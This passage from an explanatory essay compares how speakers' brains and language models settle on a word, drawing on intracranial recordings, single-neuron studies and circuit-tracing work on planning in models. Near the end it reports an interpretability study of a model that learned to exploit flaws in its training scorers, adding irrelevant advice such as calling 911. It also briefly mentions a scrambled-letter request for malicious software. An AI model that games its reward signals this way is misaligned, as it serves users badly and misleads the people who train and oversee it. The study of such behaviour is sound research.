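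The task also limits what the recordings can show about word choice. According to National Geographic, the patients recited sentences that the researchers had asked them to say, so, like the typists whom Zhang and colleagues recorded, they did not choose the words. The errors under stimulation may have come from selection or from a later step. Live Science likens them to the errors of Wernicke's aphasia, which include confusions of both meaning and sound.

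The signal may still help identify the word a person is about to say. Silva, Chang and colleagues used activity in the area to decode words that two paralysed people, unable to speak after strokes, were trying to say. Decoders usually rely on motor areas, which a stroke may destroy, so decoding the plan for a whole word could give some patients another way to communicate.

"Couch" has one syllable and "sofa" has two, so a good enough recording from Wernicke's area might show which word the guest was about to say. Her plan for "couch" would presumably look much the same whether she had chosen the word to be polite or had used it since childhood.

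## What neurons carry before a word in free conversation

In most of the experiments described so far, a picture or a script determined what the speaker said. But patients who spend days in hospital with electrodes in place also chat with relatives, nurses and one another, choosing their own words, and several groups have recorded their brain activity during these conversations.

### One word in two brains

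Zada, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *A shared model-based linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts*, recorded five pairs of patients with epilepsy as they talked face to face. Half of the words the patients used occurred only once in a conversation, so the researchers could not average the brain's responses over many repetitions of each word. They used GPT-2's contextual embeddings instead. Words with related meanings have similar embeddings, so an equation fitted to the responses to "sofa" and "chair" can help predict the response to a single occurrence of "couch".

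They fitted separate encoding models to the speaker's and the listener's brain activity. The speaker's activity was most predictable about 250 milliseconds before a word began, roughly when Silva and Chang's signal appeared in Wernicke's area. The listener's activity was most predictable about 250 milliseconds after the word began.

Next, they used the weights from one brain to predict activity in the other:

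r(s, t) = correlation between Xβ(s) and y(t)

Here X contains the embeddings, β(s) is the weights fitted to the speaker's activity at delay s, and y(t) is the listener's recorded activity at delay t. The value of r was highest when s fell before the word and t after it. It would have been highest where s and t are equal if both brains carried the same features at the same moment. Some of the features in the speaker's brain before she says "couch" therefore reappear in the listener's brain after he hears it. These shared features are probably only part of what each brain carries, since Yamashita and colleagues found that predictions usually got worse when they swapped the weights for speaking and listening.

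Contextual embeddings predicted activity better than static ones, and better than descriptions of each word's grammar or of the mouth movements that produce it. When Zada and colleagues combined contextual embeddings, grammar and articulation in one equation, grammar and articulation added almost nothing, even in the motor areas that control speech, probably because contextual embeddings already contain much of this information. That makes them good for prediction but less useful for finding out which property of "couch" the speaker's brain was handling.

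*A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space captures the neural basis* (2025) separated some of these properties in four patients, using recordings made around the clock during their hospital stays. The recordings included about 50 hours of the patients' own speech and 50 hours of listening. The researchers used Whisper, a program that turns recorded speech into text, and took "speech" embeddings from the part that processes sound and "language" embeddings from the part that produces text.

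While the patients were talking, speech embeddings predicted activity at 274 of 644 electrodes and language embeddings at 154. Correlations reached 0.50, or a quarter of the variance, which is high for this field. Speech embeddings predicted activity better in areas that control articulation, and language embeddings did better in areas such as the inferior frontal gyrus. Before a speaker said a word, the language embeddings fit the activity first and the speech embeddings fit it later. After a listener heard a word, the order was reversed.

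Zhang and colleagues found a similar progression from word to letter in typists, but the typists were reproducing a sentence they had just read. The order also seems to hold in free conversation, when people choose what to say. However, the researchers in the conversation study computed both sets of embeddings from the words the patients said, so they could tell when properties of "couch" became detectable, but not whether "sofa" had also been a candidate or when it dropped out.

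### Probable and improbable words

The closest that anyone has come to studying choice in free conversation is a comparison of predictable and unpredictable words. Goldstein, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Information-making processes in the speaker's brain drive human conversations*, a preprint, report a study of four patients with the same amount of recorded speech as the Whisper study. They proceeded in four steps:

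1. Llama 2 ranked the possible next words at each point in a conversation, using the 32 tokens up to that point.
2. The researchers called the 30 per cent of spoken words that Llama 2 predicted best "probable" and the 30 per cent it predicted worst "improbable", and left out the rest.
3. They fitted separate encoding models to the two groups. They used static embeddings, so that a word had the same numbers whether it was probable or improbable in its context.
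4. They compared how well the two models predicted brain activity between 500 and 100 milliseconds before a word began, and again after it had begun.

When the patients were listening, activity before a word fitted the embeddings of probable words better than those of improbable ones, mainly in the inferior frontal gyrus. The 2022 podcast study had found the same. After a word began, the fit was better for improbable words at 52 of 119 electrodes and for probable words at 13.

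When the same patients were speaking, improbable words already had the advantage before the word began, at 110 of 123 electrodes compared with only 4 for probable words. All four patients and the other people in the room also paused for an extra 100 to 150 milliseconds before an improbable word and took longer to pronounce it.

Rare words are harder to retrieve, which could have explained the difference, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only words that appeared in both groups, such as "couch" after "I slept on the" and "couch" after "We had an argument about the". The pauses and the difference in brain activity remained, as they did with a second measure of probability. The difference in brain activity also remained with GPT-2 in place of Llama 2 and with grammatical words such as "the" left out.

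Schönmann and colleagues' objection to early signals in listeners does not explain the result for speakers. Links between neighbouring words are strongest for predictable words, so they should have favoured the probable group. The speakers' brains showed the opposite, so these links may even have hidden part of the difference.

The pause before a word is one of two other explanations that deserve more attention. When a speaker hesitates before an improbable word, more of the half-second before it is silent, and less of her brain activity in that time relates to the previous word. The signal for the coming word might then be easier to detect without being any stronger. Comparing probable and improbable words that follow equally long pauses would test this.

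The other explanation is that improbable words may be more varied. In a simple case, the highest correlation an encoding model can reach is

r = √(V / (V + N))

where V is the variance in activity that comes from differences between the words and N is the variance from everything else. If V is 1 and N is 3, r is 0.5. Suppose the probable words resemble one another more, so that V is only 0.25. Then r falls to 0.28, even though the brain responds to each word exactly as before. Using the same words in both groups reduces this problem, but it may not remove it if some words are much more common in one group than in the other.

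The count of 110 electrodes against 4 also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers tested each electrode by comparing the two groups at 17 delays. They averaged activity over 200-millisecond windows that started 25 milliseconds apart, so neighbouring windows shared seven-eighths of their data. The 17 comparisons were therefore far from independent, and a small difference could easily pass the test. All the electrodes came from only four people. Still, chance alone would be unlikely to make nearly all the electrodes show a difference in the same direction.

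The longer pauses are good evidence that some process takes extra time before an improbable word. Goldstein and colleagues propose that the speaker's brain has additional processes for producing informative words, and that language models lack them because they draw every token by the same procedure. The final draw does work the same way for every token, but the study recorded only brains, so it can't show whether a model's layers also do something different before an unexpected word.

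The preprint also suggests that the speaker's brain aims to defy the listener's expectations, but that doesn't follow from the data. If the guest had slept in the bath, she would have said "bath" because it was true, and her host's surprise would have been a side effect. An earlier version, *Information-making processes in the speaker's brain drive human conversations forward*, points out that a random word, such as "cow", is surprising but tells the reader very little, and concludes that surprise can't be the whole explanation. Both versions acknowledge that very little is known about how speakers select informative words.

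### Unexpected ideas and unexpected wording

A word can be improbable because the speaker has an unexpected thing to say or because she expresses an ordinary thing in an unexpected way. The probability of a word is roughly the probability of the idea multiplied by the probability of the word given that idea. Surprisal is a logarithm, so the two parts add up:

surprisal of the word = surprisal of the idea + surprisal of the wording

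The table applies this to four endings of "I slept on the", with invented probabilities.

| Word | Probability of the idea | Probability of the word, given the idea | Surprisal of the idea (bits) | Surprisal of the wording (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| couch | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| sofa | 0.5 | 0.39 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| settee | 0.5 | 0.002 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| trampoline | 0.001 | 1 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

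"Settee" and "trampoline" are equally improbable, so both would go into the improbable group. But only "settee" is an unusual choice of word, because someone who slept on a trampoline can hardly call it anything else. In ordinary conversation, most improbable words are probably more like "trampoline", because people have new things to report more often than they use an unusual synonym. If so, the extra activity and the longer pauses may have more to do with unusual ideas than with choosing between words.

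The comparison would also miss the guest's choice between "couch" and "sofa". About 70 per cent of the words in the conversations were among Llama 2's top 22 guesses, and the improbable words were those it ranked lower. Both "couch" and "sofa" should rank near the top after "I slept on the", so both would be in the probable group, and a study that contrasts the two groups would not compare them with each other.

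A language model's probabilities also leave out what the people in the room know about one another. Goldstein and colleagues give the example of a patient who loves frozen bananas. His family would expect him to mention them, but Llama 2 would assign the words a low probability. Similarly, the guest's husband would find "couch" more predictable than the model's probability implies. Goldstein and colleagues think that such mistakes make the groups less distinct, so the difference between them looks smaller than it is.

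### Cells that respond to the sounds of a planned word

Single neurons may carry information that is lost in the combined signal at an electrode. For *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans*, Khanna, Muñoz and colleagues (2024) studied five patients who were awake during brain surgery. They inserted a thin silicon probe into the back of the left middle frontal gyrus, a region involved in planning words, and separated the activity of 272 individual neurons.

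The patients together produced 4,263 words in a task, not in free conversation. The task led them to say a wide range of words without first hearing them. In the half-second before a word, the firing of 127 neurons, or 47 per cent, was related to the sounds the word would contain. Some neurons responded to consonants made with the lips, such as "p" and "b", and others to consonants made with the back of the tongue, such as "k" and "g".

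"Couch" begins with a "k" sound, and "sofa" has no consonant of that kind. A cell that prefers such sounds should therefore fire differently before the two words, even though they mean the same thing. Recordings of single cells could then show which word is coming when a scan of word meanings could not.

About a quarter of the neurons also responded to particular syllables. "Casting" and "stacking" contain the same sounds in a different order, so knowing which sounds a word contains isn't enough to tell them apart. The syllable neurons fired more for their preferred syllable than for the same sounds in another order or split between two syllables. The neurons' combined activity also predicted word parts that carry meaning or grammar.

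Khanna and colleagues then tested whether these cells respond to speech sounds regardless of who produces them. They recorded from 126 neurons while three of the patients listened to words. Thirty-seven neurons responded to particular sounds the patients heard, but only 10 of the 126 responded to particular sounds both when the patients listened and when they planned to speak. The cells that responded during listening carried no detectable information about the sounds of planned words. Planning "couch" and hearing it therefore involve largely different cells, at least in this small region.

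### Grammar and meaning in single cells

Jing Cai has studied conversation at both scales. *Natural language processing models reveal neural dynamics of human conversation* (Cai, Hadjinicolaou and colleagues, 2025) used language models to relate brain activity to what people said and heard. Cai and another team also recorded the 579 neurons mentioned earlier, and published the results in *Nature* in June 2026. Eight patients with epilepsy, who had microelectrodes in their frontal and temporal lobes, answered questions and talked about subjects such as their health and feelings. They said 10,460 words in 1,895 sentences.

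Software analysed the grammar of every sentence, and the researchers looked for cells whose firing before a word matched the analysis. According to Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscience breakthrough uses AI to uncover the cellular building blocks*, they found several kinds:

- About 9 per cent of the cells, or roughly 52, responded to a part of speech, such as nouns or verbs.
- About 16 per cent, or 93, responded to how deeply a word was embedded in the structure of its sentence.
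- About 10 per cent, or 58, responded to a word's grammatical relation to another word, for example whether it would be a subject or an object.
- Only about 2 per cent, or 12, carried information about both grammar and meaning.

In "I slept on the couch", the word "couch" belongs to three nested phrases, "the couch", "on the couch" and "slept on the couch", so it is more deeply embedded than "I". But "sofa" would have the same depth, part of speech and relation to "on", so a cell that responds only to grammar should fire the same way before either word. Only cells that respond to meaning or sound could fire differently, and the two words mean nearly the same thing.

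The signals in Dolan's account peaked about one second before the word, compared with a quarter of a second in Zada and colleagues' recordings. A speaker says two or three words in a second, so the guest's neurons might carry information about "couch" while she was still saying "slept". NIH's *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (2026) adds that the researchers' models could distinguish between similar words and phrases.

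The researchers used a language model to represent each word in its context, and found that up to five preceding words affected how well these representations matched neural firing. In controls, they randomly swapped sentences or replaced the words with meaningless ones. The model could then no longer predict the firing, so its earlier success must have depended on what the patients were saying.

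However, these controls remove the preceding words as well as the upcoming one. The contextual embedding of "couch" also reflects "slept on the", which the guest is saying when the signal peaks. Her neurons might be responding mostly to those words. A stricter control would keep "I slept on the" and replace only the last word, for example with "roof". If the predictions got worse, the early activity would have to contain information about "couch" itself.

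In its summary, Mass General Brigham says the team also found that neurons and language models process language in similar ways. The objections to inferring a shared mechanism from successful predictions apply to single neurons too.

The hippocampus shows a different time course. *Mirror manifolds*, a 2025 preprint, describes recordings from single neurons in this region while patients talked with healthy partners. The cells carried information about the meaning of both spoken and heard words. This information was strongest at about the moment the patients said a word, or just after they heard one. A signal that peaks as the guest says "couch" is a less likely source of her choice than one that peaks a second earlier, though a choice made early could still produce its strongest signal later.

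The study also examined whether a word produces the same pattern of activity whoever says it. Each pattern can be represented as an arrow in a space with one dimension for every neuron. If the arrows for "hand" pointed the same way when the patient and the partner said it, the cells would record the meaning but not the speaker. If the arrows were at right angles, the patterns would have nothing in common. The arrows lay between these extremes, so the cells preserved some of the general meaning and also distinguished the speakers. This separation was greatest for names and body parts, perhaps because "my hand" refers to a different hand depending on who is talking.

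If the same holds for furniture, the guest's "couch" and her host's "couch" would produce partly overlapping patterns. Researchers could then look for a trace of his word in her hippocampus before she used it. Finding one would suggest that she remembered the word, but they would still not know whether she used it to be polite.

### Words in small patches of cortex

Gadonneix, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches*, analysed recordings from two people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Each person had several microelectrode arrays in the brain. There were eight arrays in total, each with 64 electrodes and just over 3 millimetres on a side. The two participants together tried to say about 20,000 sentences.

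Most patches of cortex carried information about words, syllables and individual sounds, although the researchers had expected different patches to specialise in each. For each array, the researchers picked the ten electrodes that best reflected sounds, the ten best for syllables and the ten best for words. An average of 9.3 electrodes appeared on all three lists, compared with about 0.24 expected from random selection.

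Part of this overlap may arise because an electrode that happens to be close to active cells gives a clearer signal for every property of speech. A word also nearly always has the same sounds, so cells that responded only to the "k" in "couch" would still carry some information about which word it was, and a decoder could use this to predict the word's embedding.

The same patch also carried information about several successive words at once. The pattern for each word changed over time, so it was different before the person said the word than afterwards. Gadonneix and colleagues think this change keeps the words from interfering with one another. For the guest, activity related to "slept" and "couch" could be present in the same few millimetres of cortex without either word displacing the other.

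These speakers did not choose their words either, because the sentences appeared on a screen. Information about a word first peaked at about the time its sentence appeared, which the researchers attribute to reading the sentence and retrieving its words. A signal that precedes a word by a second or more may therefore reflect the text on the screen in a reading task, but a plan or the words that came before in a conversation.

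### How accurately a decoder can identify a word

*Decoding semantics from natural speech using human intracranial EEG*, a 2025 preprint by Pescatore, Zhang and colleagues, examines the meaning of speech. Most work on speech implants, they write, has tried to reconstruct sounds, with high accuracy in controlled experiments. Fourteen patients with electrodes deep in the brain each talked with an experimenter for between 16 and 92 minutes about everyday topics such as films, family and travel. On average, each patient spoke 2,696 words, 621 of them different.

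That is too little speech to train a decoder for each word. So the researchers used static embeddings to sort the words into ten groups of related meaning, and trained a decoder to predict the next word's group. "Sisters" and "family", for example, went into the same group. From neural activity before the word, the decoder picked the right group 20.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 10 per cent by chance. Its best result for a single patient was 26.5 per cent.

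The table compares this with Khanna and colleagues' results. For sounds and syllables, the score is the probability that the decoder ranks a word containing a given sound or syllable above one without it, so guessing should give about 0.5.

| What the decoder identified | Kind of speech | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds in the coming word (Khanna and colleagues) | Structured task | 0.75 | 0.48 |
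| Syllables in the coming word (Khanna and colleagues) | Structured task | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| One of ten groups of meaning (Pescatore and colleagues) | Free conversation | 20.9% | 10% |
| One of seven groups of consonants (Pescatore and colleagues) | Free conversation | 15.9% | 15.1% |

The last row was a control. The decoder could not identify consonants, so its success with meaning probably did not come from preparations to pronounce the word.

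A decoder that is right 20.9 per cent of the time, twice the chance level, still supplies little information. Identifying one of ten equally common groups takes 3.3 bits, and the decoder supplies about 0.07 bits if its errors are spread evenly over the other groups. By comparison, Llama 2's top prediction, made from the transcript alone, was exactly the right word about 25 per cent of the time in Goldstein and colleagues' conversations.

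The small amount of information might also concern the topic of conversation more than the next word. The decoder did about as well with the last 100 milliseconds before a word as with the last 900, and the slower brain waves contributed most. One would expect both results if the activity reflected a topic, such as family, that lasted for many words. Pescatore and colleagues shuffled the word labels to confirm the chance level, but shuffling also breaks up the topics, so it can't rule out this explanation. Testing the decoder on a conversation about a new topic would be more informative.

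Even a perfect version of this decoder would not distinguish "couch" from "sofa", because both would almost certainly belong to the same group. A decoder of sounds could distinguish them, but only after the speaker had begun to prepare one or both words.

### An experiment on words with the same meaning

These recordings show that a speaker's brain carries information about a word before she says it, but not what made her prefer that word. If researchers found a clear signal for "couch" two seconds before the guest said it, they would know she had probably settled on the word by then, but they would still have to explain why she chose it.

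An experiment could get closer by giving speakers a choice between words with nearly the same meaning. Patients with electrodes could describe pictures to a partner, including many pictures with two everyday names, like the couch that Peterson and Savoy used. For each patient, the researchers would select pairs of names that the patient uses about equally often. They would also check that a language model gives both names a similar probability in the sentence.

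The experiment would need two kinds of trial. In some, the experimenter would tell the patient whether to say "couch" or "sofa". These trials would show how the brain prepares each name without having to choose. In the others, the patient could use either name. A decoder trained on the instructed trials could then estimate when one name began to dominate in the free ones. Any earlier activity that predicted the patient's choice would be a possible cause of it.

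The researchers could also influence the choice by having the partner use one of the two names earlier in the conversation, picked at random for each picture. Suppose that hearing "couch" raised the share of "couch" choices from 40 to 60 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance threshold, the researchers would need about 95 free choices after each name, or 190 in all. Too few would occur in ordinary conversation, but the researchers could collect enough by using many pictures and pairs of names.

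If a trace of the partner's word in the patient's brain predicted whether the patient repeated that word, it would connect a particular cause with a particular choice. The evidence would be stronger if brief stimulation weakened the trace and made the patient less likely to repeat the word.

To separate politeness from easier retrieval, the researchers could have patients hear the word sometimes from the partner and sometimes from a recorded announcement. If patients copied both equally often, politeness would be a poor explanation. It would be a better one if they copied only the partner, although people may also pay more attention to a partner than to a recording. The researchers could make this comparison without electrodes. Brain recordings would help most with a patient who sometimes copies out of politeness and sometimes because the word comes to mind more easily, provided the two leave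 different neural traces.

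## What full access to a language model explains about one word

Even an ideal experiment on "couch" and "sofa" would record only a tiny part of each patient's brain. A researcher with a copy of a language model can read and change every value in it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how useful this kind of access is by applying neuroscience methods to a computer chip that engineers understood completely.

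### A chip with nothing hidden

The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other engineers had photographed it under a microscope, mapped its 3,510 transistors and written a simulator that gives the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

They first imitated studies of brain damage by disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each of three games could still draw its first picture. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. The transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers. But if Donkey Kong were the only game that needed a carry while starting up, someone who knew nothing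 else about the chip might conclude that a transistor that handles the carry in 1 + 1 was specific to Donkey Kong.

Jonas and Kording next looked for tuning, a relation between a cell's activity and some property of the world. A few transistors switched much more often at particular brightnesses of the last pixel on the screen, but the examples they present had no direct role in setting the brightness. Correlations were also uninformative. Most pairs of transistors seemed nearly independent, yet larger groups changed state together far more often than independent transistors would, a pattern neuroscientists have also found in real neurons. When they reduced the activity of the whole chip to six patterns, some of these followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Knowing about these signals doesn't explain how the chip runs a game.

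An engineer explains the chip in levels. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders form part of a unit that carries out instructions one after another. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy. Jonas and Kording blame this partly on the games, which use many functions at once, so no single lesion isolates one of them. They also had no theory to guide the search, whereas someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one.

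Brains differ from chips in many ways, and the same methods might work better on them. But the result suggests that recording everything in a language model may not be enough to explain "couch". The researcher also needs to divide the model into meaningful parts and find out how they work together.

### From neurons to features

The artificial neurons are the obvious parts of a model to study, but a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) attribute this to superposition, in which a model that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. An invented example with two neurons and three concepts shows how this can work.

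| Concept in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 1 | 0 |
| Music | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Law | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If neuron 1 is at −0.5, the text could be about music or law. To test for a concept, one multiplies the activity of each neuron by the concept's value for that neuron and adds the results. A text about furniture scores 1 for furniture and −0.5 for both music and law. A text about furniture and music produces activities of 0.5 and 0.87, which score about 0.5 for both of those concepts and −1 for law. So a positive score means the concept is present. The scheme fails if all three concepts occur together, because their values cancel and leave both neurons at 0. It works well only when few of the possible concepts are present at once.

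Nobody gives researchers the table for a real model, so they train a second network to discover the patterns. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the parts of the model that process each token position separately, but not the attention heads. The transcoder's units are called features. Training tries to make this sum small:

Σ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ × (a measure of how active the features are)

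Here y is the output of the original part at one layer, ŷ is the transcoder's imitation of it, and the sum runs over the layers. The second term keeps most features at zero for each token, which encourages each feature to represent something fairly specific. λ sets how strongly it does this. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token.

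People label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the tokens it makes more likely. The labels are rough, and the features can be narrower than researchers want. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completed with "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve. A search for the feature behind "couch" might likewise find several features, each active in different contexts.

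### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how the active features contributed to one token. Ameisen and colleagues build it in six steps:

1. They put the transcoder's features in place of the parts it imitates. The result is called the replacement model. For a small test model, its most likely next token matched the original's on half of the prompts, in a test that excluded the easiest tokens.
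2. For the prompt they want to explain, they add whatever the features failed to reproduce, as "error nodes". They also fix the attention heads' choice of which earlier tokens to draw on, and some scaling factors, at their values in the original model. The output then matches the original exactly for this prompt.
3. They draw a node for every active feature at every position, every token in the prompt, every error and the most likely next tokens.
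4. They connect the nodes. The strength of a connection is the activation of the first node multiplied by a weight, so a feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2.
5. They remove the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour that the graph explains.
6. They group similar features by hand and test the result by changing those features in the original model.

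Because of the second step, the contributions to a node simply add up. An engineer could therefore divide the half-point between "couch" and "sofa" in the toy model among its sources. With invented numbers, the division might look like this:

| Source | Contribution to "couch" | Contribution to "sofa" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features for furniture one can sleep on | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Features for American English | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
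| The word "couch" earlier in the conversation | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Error nodes | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total score | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The furniture features account for half of the score of "couch" but none of its lead over "sofa", while the error nodes account for a fifth of the score and two-fifths of the lead. Errors can therefore matter more in a choice between near-synonyms, where the contributions from clearly identifiable features largely cancel.

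The sixth step is needed because the replacement model may reach the same output in a different way from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues used the graphs to calculate how much one feature influences another, then compared this with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good for effects one layer later and became much worse over many layers.

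### How "rabbit" came to end a line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses these graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The program took the most likely token at every step, so chance played no part in the result. According to Anthropic, the researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought and would combine rhyme and meaning only at the last word.

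The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them. The "rabbit" features then contributed to features at the end of the second line that make the model say "rabbit".

The researchers then changed these features in the model itself. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". To check whether the location mattered, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a feature for "green" at each token in turn. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break.

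The early features also affected the words in between. A graph for the word "like" showed the "rabbit" features activating other features that typically precede a comparison. Suppressing the "rabbit" features replaced the comparison with wording that suited "habit". Lindsey and colleagues call this planning, because the model represents possible endings in advance and the leading candidate influences the words that come before it.

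The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", injecting "green" produced a line about a meadow's "verdant green". The line makes sense but does not rhyme, so these features can determine an ending even when the rhyme scheme requires a different one.

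This is stronger evidence about how a word was produced than anyone has for a human speaker. Recordings suggest that the guest may have selected "couch" before she said "slept", but nobody can remove that selection and hear how the rest of her sentence changes.

The explanation still depends on which alternative the word is compared with. The sound of "grab it" explains why the line ended in "rabbit" rather than "hare", but not why it ended in "rabbit" rather than "habit", since both words rhyme with it. The carrot probably made "rabbit" more likely than "habit", but the steps that Lindsey and colleagues describe lead from the sound to both words.

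The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, either the transcoder missed the features or the model did not plan. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and say that even there they describe only a small fraction of what the model does.

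### Looking for plans in other models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiment on Claude, so they study models that anyone can download. Neuronpedia describes a joint effort by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode to replicate and extend this kind of work. A public program called *circuit-tracer* computes the graphs.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for planning. An early representation must cause a later word (forward planning), and it must shape the words leading up to that word so that they fit it (backward planning). They first tested planning one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should produce "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Of the models in which they traced features, the largest, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, usually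 got such cases right, while the smallest always produced "a".

In the 14-billion model, features for "accountant" were active before the model produced the article. Removing such features made "an" less likely. In models that had wrongly produced "a", multiplying the features' activity by five made "an" much more likely, but doing the same to random features did not. These results give a good explanation of one word, which is that the model produces "an" rather than "a" because a word beginning with a vowel is coming.

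Couplets gave a weaker result. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened a different one. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for ordinary rhymes. But the words before the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. So these models did some forward planning but little backward planning.

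Other studies disagree about how common planning is, partly because they rely on different evidence. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes, which are decoders fitted to a model's activations. In the Qwen-3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model had clearly more information about the coming rhyme at the line break than at later positions. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so this result is compatible with planning but doesn't establish it.

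Jacopin (2026) found a case of this kind in *Planning or Improvisation?*, which studied four open models with 0.6 billion to 2.6 billion parameters. In one of them, Gemma 2, injecting a word at the line break made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 attempts, but had no detectable effect on the rhyme at the end of that line.

In a further test without features, Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical up to the line break except for the last word before it, which set a different rhyme. He copied every value at the line break from one poem into the other and let Gemma 2 write the next line. If those values contained a plan for the rhyme, the new line should often have switched to the other poem's rhyme. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he copied nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

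The copied values differed between the two poems, so they carried information about the preceding word, but the model did not use it at that point to choose the next rhyme. A researcher who could only record activity might have mistaken this information for a plan. The same mistake is possible with signals that precede a speaker's words.

Jacopin does not think this refutes the result for Claude, a much larger model. It may mean that small models choose a rhyme only when they reach it. The effect also depended greatly on which feature was injected. In one small model, one feature multiplied the target word's probability by 3.5, and another multiplied it by 33,860. Even with the second feature, the probability reached only 0.9 per cent, because it had started near zero.

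### Different graphs for the same word

Two researchers studying the same model and prompt can get different graphs if they use different transcoders. When Ameisen and colleagues asked a model for the country that goes with Copenhagen, an ordinary transcoder, which has separate features for each layer, produced a chain of seven steps that all represented Copenhagen. A cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The second graph is easier to read, but it may hide steps the model actually takes.

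*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines this problem in a toy network whose workings the researchers knew. The transcoder replaced multi-step processes with sums of single steps that gave the same answers. The pressure to keep features inactive can encourage this, because one direct step may need less activity than two. The researchers also found preliminary signs of the problem in real language models, where the two kinds of transcoder sometimes implied sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

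Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could go from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or it could have learned a direct link between Dallas and Austin. Both routes give the same output, so a graph that omits Texas may look just as good as one that includes it.

An intervention can separate the two routes. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for Texas in Claude with features for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento", which a direct link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced. But they also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so both routes contributed to the original answer. In such a case, the question of which route produced the word has no single answer.

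### What a good graph leaves open

Reconstruction errors account for a sizeable part of what remains unexplained. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22 per cent, and errors can be concentrated where they most hinder an explanation. When someone used scrambled letters to ask Claude for malicious software, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph showed that features for refusing were active, but not what had activated them.

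Attention is a more serious gap for word choice. The graphs show what information an attention head moved, but not why it drew on one earlier word rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". Claude continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but it does not show that the model attended to that word because it came right after "Aunt".

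The same would happen if a user had written "couch" and the model repeated it. The graph could show that the user's word contributed 0.4 to the score, but not whether the model used that word because of an instruction to match the user's vocabulary or because it tends to repeat recent words. To find out, an engineer could remove the instruction and compare the probabilities.

Graphs describe a finished model, so they also don't explain why training produced its connections. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, and that models acquire it only after exhausting simpler ways of improving their predictions. Training may also do little to encourage planning. If a model in training predicts "a" where the text has "an", it still receives "an" as input for its next prediction, so the mistake doesn't prevent it from predicting "accountant". Training would encourage planning more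 if the model had to continue from its own words. This hypothesis is about models in general and doesn't explain any particular connection, such as one that favours "couch".

Finally, there is the random draw. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that had learned to exploit known flaws in the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, the programs gave higher scores to answers that told people to call the emergency services when the subject was law, or urged them to vote when it was politics. When a user asked for the top law schools, the model listed them and then added an irrelevant reminder to call 911.

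The researchers had the model continue from the end of the list 50 times. It mentioned 911 in 42 per cent of the continuations and urged the user to vote in 56 per cent. The graph for the original answer contained features for both. When the researchers suppressed the features related to the scoring flaws, the figures fell to 6 per cent and 0. The suppressed features were therefore a major cause of both kinds of irrelevant advice, but which kind appeared in a particular answer depended on the numbers the program drew, as the choice between "couch" and "sofa" does in the toy model.

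## Whether people and models can say why they chose a word

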